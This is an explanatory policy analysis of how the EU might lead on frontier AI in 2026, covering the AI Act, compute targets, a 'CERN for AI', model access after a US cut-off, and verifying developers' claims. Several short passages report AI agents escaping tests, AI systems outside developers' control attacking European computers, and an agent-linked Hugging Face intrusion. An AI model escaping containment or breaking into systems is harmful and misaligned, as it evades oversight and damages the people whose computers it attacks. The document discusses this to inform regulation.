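Critics argue that the EU cannot keep setting rules for an industry it does not have. GIS Reports' *The AI Act* predicts that companies will most likely raise prices or sell Europeans limited versions of their products, while start-ups that cannot afford to comply leave the market. Europe would then have fewer AI companies and less expertise, and other countries would have less reason to follow it. The argument rests on scenarios, with no data on companies that have left.

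Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* warned in early 2024 that European developers might keep their models small to avoid the rules on systemic risk, and so stay far behind the frontier. It also said that an EU seal of approval could make a model more attractive to buyers, but left open which effect would be stronger.

The timing makes it less likely that the Act caused Europe's lag. More than a year before the duties on model providers applied, Bruegel noted that the EU had no very large models. The prospect of regulation could have discouraged some investors earlier, but Europe's shortage of capital and computing power explains the lag at least as plausibly. Evidence from the GDPR is also inconclusive. Siegmann and Anderljung cite one study, based on interviews with German start-ups, that could not establish whether the law had helped or harmed innovation, and another that found it favoured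 large companies.

Nagrath, who writes for ITIF, an American think tank with corporate funders, argues that the Act's costs fall disproportionately on American companies. If she is right about frontier models, that partly undermines the European critics' case, because the rules for those models cannot be the main burden on European developers. The high-risk rules could still hurt European start-ups.

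Defenders of the Act reply that rules are the EU's main source of influence. Bradford pointed out that the EU has no army and a budget of only about 1% of its economic output, but can regulate cheaply because companies and national governments bear most of the cost. On this view, the EU would gain little by weakening its rules and would give up the one thing American developers need from it, permission to sell to Europeans. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, took this position in September 2026, saying that the EU wants the newest models but will not compromise on safety (Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*).

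The companies' signatures and their promises to comply support this reply. Constantin's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (2026) adds less direct evidence. In September 2026, Amodei called for outside evaluators to check AI models, a practice EU law already largely covers. A company that accepts a duty in Europe and then wants it at home behaves as Bradford's theory predicts. But Amodei did not credit the EU, and Anthropic had its own reasons to want evaluators.

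The defenders lack a clear case of a developer making a model safer worldwide because of the AI Act. The Commission's planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could produce one. If the Commission made either company contain its tests better, it could hardly limit the change to Europe, because an agent that escapes from a test in California can break into a computer anywhere.

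## What would the EU have to build and decide in order to lead?

On 16 September 2026, Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that Europe could gain more than anyone from frontier AI without developing the leading models itself. She wanted the EU to help slow the race between developers, test models with countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom, and use AI in its factories, hospitals and farms. To do this, the EU would need more people who can test frontier models, ways to check what developers report, and access to American models that Washington cannot suddenly cut off. Some governments also want European frontier models, which would cost far more. The EU's leaders have not yet chosen between these aims.

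### From independence to pacing

Von der Leyen had aimed higher in 2025. At the Paris AI summit that February, she said global leadership was "still up for grabs", according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Back to the future*. In September 2025 she called for "Europe's independence moment", which included control over the technologies that drive its economies (European Commission, *State of the Union 2025*, 2025). *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls the 2026 position a major shift. The EU still plans large new computing centres, so its goal has changed more than its spending.

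Von der Leyen's phrase "pace the frontier" came from an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published four days earlier. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) lists the essay's three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies with employee-like access, shared safety standards among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with China where possible. Amodei did not propose a halt, and he thought American developers could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed, so Europe would have little say over the pace. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale".

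The speech contained two promises on frontier AI. One was to keep working with like-minded countries on evaluation, verification and early warning (European Commission, *State of the Union 2026*, 2026). The other was to invite the main frontier developers to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to slow down (Reuters, *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks*, 2026). By early December, there was no public sign that this meeting had taken place.

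More has happened on the economic side. On 30 November Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, presented a plan for six areas, including healthcare, robotics and defence. It would build on Europe's strengths in engineering and manufacturing instead of concentrating on the largest models, according to Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*. The plan is only advice, and the Commission is consulting on it until 22 January 2027. Europe is still far from getting the most value out of AI. Adevărul's *Europa vrea să recupereze decalajul față de SUA și China* reports that Snabe's team found only about one company in five uses it, mainly for writing, marketing and office work. Von der Leyen gave a higher figure in Dublin, 37% of businesses in 2025.

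### The November letter

In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain set different priorities in a letter to the European Council. They argued that systemic risk had changed profoundly during 2026 because models such as Anthropic's Mythos had acquired dangerous hacking skills and AI systems outside their developers' control had attacked European computers. Uuk reports that they asked the EU to fully enforce the AI Act, build the capacity to check providers' claims, and support Canada's proposal for a Technology Stability Board.

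The EU could enforce its rules and check claims with its own powers and money, while the board depends on other governments. The signatories also said these measures would help European companies. That is plausible for companies that build on other developers' models and need to know those models are safe, but less obvious for Mistral, which could face the same checks as its American rivals.

In the same month, 59 European founders and scientists wrote to the EU's leaders. Their five demands included a dedicated AI budget, less red tape, easier access to capital and new research institutes, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026). None concerned safety testing or enforcement, so the two accounts the leaders received of what Europe lacks hardly overlapped.

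### Twenty options for five futures

The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* tries to cover both. CFG, the Brussels think tank, starts from the problem that nobody knows how fast AI will advance, so a plan that suits one future may fail in another. It describes five:

- **Plateau:** progress slows, and capable models spread widely.
- **Big AI:** a few companies control the best models.
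- **Arms Race:** the United States and China compete, and safety suffers.
- **Diplomacy:** a serious incident or strong evidence of danger pushes governments to cooperate.
- **Takeoff:** AI systems automate their own development.

Evaluators scored more than 40 policies on urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance across the five futures. CFG kept 20 and marked six as very urgent: a single European capital market, better-paid AI experts in government, special zones for data centres, AI-powered cyber defence, research on making open models harder to misuse, and basic research on AI safety.

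The scores are judgments, and CFG had campaigned for some of the winning policies for years. It also warns governments not to pick out the parts they like, because the policies depend on one another. Yet it rates the single capital market, the first item on its list, as politically difficult, so a plan that needed every part would probably fail there. Judging by CFG's own ratings, it would be better to start with the easy policies. It considers two of the 20 both popular and simple to carry out: paying for safety research and promoting the EU's Code of Practice abroad.

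### People who can test the models

The AI Office has only a few dozen safety staff. CFG wants EU institutions and governments to hire people with recent industry experience, pay them close to what companies pay, and skip the usual months of recruitment. It cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which quickly hired former OpenAI and DeepMind staff. CFG says the AI Office mostly had to settle for more junior people because of bureaucracy and salary limits.

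CFG doesn't give a price, but this would be the cheapest item on the list. Suppose the Office hired 100 engineers at a cost of €300,000 each:

100 × €300,000 = €30 million a year

The EU hopes to raise a thousand times as much for its new computing centres. Demanding tests would add to the cost, but testing a model takes much less computing power than training one.

The main objection is that people who come from AI companies may go easy on their former employers. CFG accepts this and recommends cooling-off periods, but it also wants people with recent experience, and someone who has waited a year or two knows less about the newest models. A similar problem could already arise at the AI Office. 24 Chasa's *Страхове от AI разтърсиха Силициевата долина, Европа обаче остава спокойна* reports that the Office has hired specialists from METR, a Californian non-profit that researches AI risks. OpenAI's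 researchers had also brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, about which the AI Office is now questioning OpenAI. The Office should publish how it handles such ties, although they do not make METR's people biased.

A more practical obstacle is security clearance, which can take six to 18 months. Hungary has proposed a team of independent evaluators whom governments would vet and clear in advance, and national contact points for when a company loses control of a model. In November, Finland and Estonia asked for an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models and for EU-level measures to respond to serious incidents. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* describes both proposals, neither of which was in place by early December.

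### Checking what developers report

The AI Office can check a provider's test results by demanding the model and running the tests again. Computing power is harder to check because the training is over by the time anyone asks. Suppose a provider declares 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the AI Act's threshold. Records from its data centre show that it used 30,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, for 20 days (1,728,000 seconds) at 40% of their top speed:

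30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 1,728,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25

If all those chips were training this one model, the provider declared less than half of what it used. The Office could discover this only with the data centre's records, which it may have no right to see.

CFG proposes three technical tools. Features built into chips could confirm a chip's location and the kind of task it is running. Tamper-evident logs would record training and show whether the record was later changed. Secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique, would let an evaluator and a developer produce a test result together without revealing their secrets to each other. CFG's earlier paper *Strengthening AI trustworthiness* argued that monitoring computing power was the most likely way for rival states to check each other's compliance with a treaty.

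CFG thinks Europe could run such a system as a trusted third party, because the United States and China will never trust each other's inspectors. But the technology needs years of research, and both powers would have to accept it. China in particular has reason to doubt Europe's neutrality, since the Netherlands restricts exports of advanced chipmaking machines to it. Even without such a system, an ordinary right to see cloud records would help the AI Office check models trained by companies that want to sell in Europe.

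### When Washington cut off two models

The June 2026 dispute over two Anthropic models showed that Europe could lose access to American AI it depends on. President Trump, citing national security, ordered the company to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June Anthropic disabled both for all users. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that European governments lobbied for the status of "trusted partners" when the G7 leaders met in France a few days later. Von der Leyen argued that access was in both sides' interest because their companies and financial systems rely on each other's technology.

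A business that loses access to a model can switch to a weaker one, but a regulator needs access to the particular model it is assessing. In June the AI Office could not yet demand access to Mythos 5, since its enforcement powers began only on 2 August. Even with those powers, it could not have made Anthropic ignore an American order. Its strongest sanction, removing the model from the EU market, would have been pointless because Europeans had already lost access. Agents running on the model in the United States could still have broken into European computers.

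The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the cut-off, concluded that a foreign "kill switch" was no longer hypothetical. The council wanted France and Europe to develop their own frontier research capacity. The European AI Forum, which represents the industry, wants sensitive public services to avoid any provider that a foreign government could cut off. But more than 100 experts consulted by the AI Office warned that less advanced models are an imperfect substitute, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026). A cyber defence agency that refused American models could face attackers who use better ones.

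The other approach is to make a cut-off damaging to the United States. The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* argues that sovereignty means leverage and choice, and that Europe can't afford to build its own version of every technology. Europe's strongest source of leverage is lithography, the process of printing circuits onto silicon, in which it leads the world. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggested in 2025 that the EU use this lead to secure a steady supply of American AI chips. A similar bargain could cover access to models. However, CFG points out that Europe relies on American gas and military protection, so it could suffer more than the United States if the two began withholding things from each other.

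Diplomats called the talks in June "delicate and evolving", and the terms on which the restriction ended are unclear. The partnership governments discussed was mainly about using models for cyber defence, but the AI Office would need a written guarantee that it can test any model sold in the EU, before release and during a trade dispute.

### Computing power

Europe has about 5% of the world's computing capacity for AI. The most ambitious plan to raise that share is the *Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, which more than a dozen economists, policymakers and AI experts published on 14 September 2026. They include Margrethe Vestager, a former executive vice-president of the Commission, and Philippe Aghion, a Nobel laureate in economics. They want the EU to commit €100 billion, attract €1.5 trillion from private investors and reach a 15% share by 2030, according to Tech.eu's *Europe at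 "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026). Snabe's plan has the same 15% target. The strategy's 40 or more recommendations also include an alliance of member states to secure supplies, and plans for crises caused by AI. One of the group presented the strategy to the AI Board, where the member states are represented, on 18 November.

Monika Schnitzer, another of the authors, gave a slightly lower figure for the investment. She said Europe would need another 45 gigawatts of power for data centres by 2030, at a cost of about €1.3 trillion, according to Krone's *Experten-Papier*. That makes:

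€1,300 billion ÷ 45 gigawatts ≈ €29 billion per gigawatt

The EU's flagship project is much smaller. After the Dublin summit in November, von der Leyen said Europe was mobilising around €30 billion for seven AI "gigafactories", large computing centres for training and running models. She put the investment needed for technological sovereignty at €500 billion or more, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. The gigafactories would account for 6% of that, though the €500 billion is for more than data centres. At Schnitzer's price, €30 billion would buy about one gigawatt. Snabe's team expected two American sites to have a combined 2.4 gigawatts by the end of 2026, more than all of Europe's AI capacity.

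Even the €30 billion is not secure. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* that the gigafactories have stalled because governments disagree about competitiveness spending in the EU's 2028–2034 budget. The 59 founders and scientists warned that whatever the EU leaves out of that budget will not exist before 2035, but they did not name a sum.

Permits are a constraint as well as money. They can take more than 48 months for a data centre, so a company that applied in January 2027 might have to wait until 2031, after the target date. CFG's special compute zones would offer approved sites with a single permit procedure, preferably at old coal plants that already have strong grid connections. But electricity would still be expensive. In 2023 European industry paid 158% more for it than American industry did.

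Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's national computing centre, objected to the EU's plans in early 2025. *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (Research Professional News, 2025) quotes him as saying that the EU should make the most of EuroHPC, its existing supercomputing partnership, "instead of reinventing the wheel". The AI Now Institute, an American research group, has argued that sovereignty and competitiveness are poorly defined aims and that Europe should first decide what public benefit it wants from AI. Ownership matters as well as location, because Washington may be able to restrict what a data centre in Spain does if an American company owns it.

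The case for more computing power still holds despite these objections, since European hospitals and companies will need it whoever makes the models. But the objections are a reason not to treat the 15% target as a condition for governing frontier AI. The AI Office could test every leading model with a small part of one gigafactory.

### European models and a "CERN for AI"

By the count in Snabe's plan, American organisations produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese organisations 35, and European organisations, including those in the UK, only two. Finland and Estonia believe the EU "can still compete" at the frontier and called for investment in European models, partly to gain influence over how AI develops. The experts the AI Office consulted thought that private investors would have to lead and that the EU should first remove the obstacles they face. Some also wanted public money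 for a few risky projects, including alternatives to today's methods. The experts' advice is meant to inform the Frontier AI Initiative, which the Commission is preparing.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has the most detailed proposal for a public institution, modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries run together. *CERN for AI*, published in 2024 under the name International Center for Future Generations, put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, about as much as all seven gigafactories. *Building CERN for AI* followed in early 2025 with a plan for how the institution would work.

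The institution would do research in two ways. For most subjects, a programme director would choose an ambitious goal and pay teams at universities and companies to pursue it. CFG took this model from ARPA, the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. Directors would defend their plans before outside experts, and could then spend and hire with little interference. CFG expects most programmes to fail and says that one success in ten could justify the effort. Permanent teams inside the institution would train large models and do sensitive work, such as AI for cybersecurity, under tighter security.

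At least a quarter of the computing power and staff budget would go to basic research, such as working out what happens inside a model. CFG feared that without this rule the money would drift towards quick applications. A board of member countries would have final control. Two independent expert boards would advise it, one on whether the research still served the institution's mission and the other on scaling up and releasing models. The first members would be countries in the EU and the European Economic Area, and partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Like EuroHPC, the institution could be a joint undertaking, a kind of body that the EU's treaties let it set up for research programmes.

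CFG has since lowered its expectations. In 2025 it wanted an institution that could one day push forward the world's most advanced systems. *AI Preparedness* concedes that Europe is unlikely to match the best-funded American and Chinese developers. The institution would now focus mainly on the science of trustworthy AI, which would also help Europe judge foreign companies' safety claims. This aim is more realistic, but it weakens the case for the original budget, which was meant to pay for competitive computing power. CFG still insists on frontier-scale computing but has not given a new cost estimate.

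So far the EU has only pieces of such an institution. CFG sees RAISE, the EU's new scheme for AI in science, as a possible start for the research side. The EU's existing AI factories are too small for frontier work. When CFG wrote its 2025 plan, one factory could spend at most €400 million on computing, enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's leading chips, while private companies were building clusters of more than 100,000.

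### One voice abroad

On 1 December 2026, EU ministers called for a global agreement on AI safety. Hungary's technology minister said the EU should speak with one voice and start the process. But the ministers' priorities differed, as UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* shows. Poland's representative stressed investment and automated defences against cyberattacks, Germany's wanted Europe to catch up in advanced models, and Estonia's raised propaganda and autonomous weapons.

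These differences have already weakened the EU's influence. Only eight member states signed the 20-country call for control of frontier AI when it came out in September, and France was not among them.

A common EU position would cost little money, but national governments would have to give up some control. CFG suggests that the EU decide its semiconductor policy by qualified majority, which normally requires the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. A foreign power could then no longer block a decision by putting pressure on one country. But other governments could vote to restrict Dutch exports of chipmaking machines while the Netherlands bore most of the loss, so they would probably have to offer it compensation. CFG also wants closer ties with what it calls "bridge powers", such as the UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India, which have strong technology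 industries but do not control the leading models. The EU's leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027.

### Regulator, builder or convener

The EU could try to lead in three ways, and each would have a cost beyond the money.

| Role | What the EU would need most | What it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator: decides which models are safe enough to sell in Europe | Skilled testers, guaranteed access to models, and the will to impose penalties | Control over supply, since others would still make the models |
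| Builder: develops its own frontier models | Hundreds of billions of euros, cheap power and private investors | Money for other purposes, and some independence as a judge of its own industry |
| Convener: brings governments together on tests and limits | A common position, trusted experts and partners outside Europe | Strictness, because reluctant countries would have to agree |

The roles can conflict. A government that has put billions into a developer will find it harder to keep that developer's model off the market. France and Germany argued for lighter rules in 2023 even though they had only national start-ups to protect. A builder that is behind also gains when its rivals slow down, so Washington could dismiss a European call to limit the pace of frontier AI development as self-interest. While the EU is asking the United States for trusted access, it has a reason to delay fines on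 American companies.

Von der Leyen's speech combined the roles of regulator and convener, which is the most realistic choice for the EU over the next few years. The EU already has the legal powers, and the missing staff would cost millions, not billions. The same experts could enforce the AI Act, check claims under an international agreement and advise on European models. But the EU cannot give up on technology altogether. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface told Soares and Jahangir that Europe needs enough technical depth in models and hardware to keep its advantages in applying AI. A modest research institution and some secure computing capacity would provide part of that depth and some protection against another cut-off. Competing with the American developers would require a level of spending that Europe has not agreed to even for gigafactories.

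Even with the right staff and access, the EU would still have to decide what to do if nobody can show that a system remains under meaningful human control. Uuk told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacks a credible answer. The AI Act lets the Commission keep such a model off the market, but that could deprive European companies of the best tool available while their competitors elsewhere kept using it. The Commission and national leaders would need to decide in advance what evidence they will demand from a developer, and how much economic loss they will accept if the developer can't provide it.
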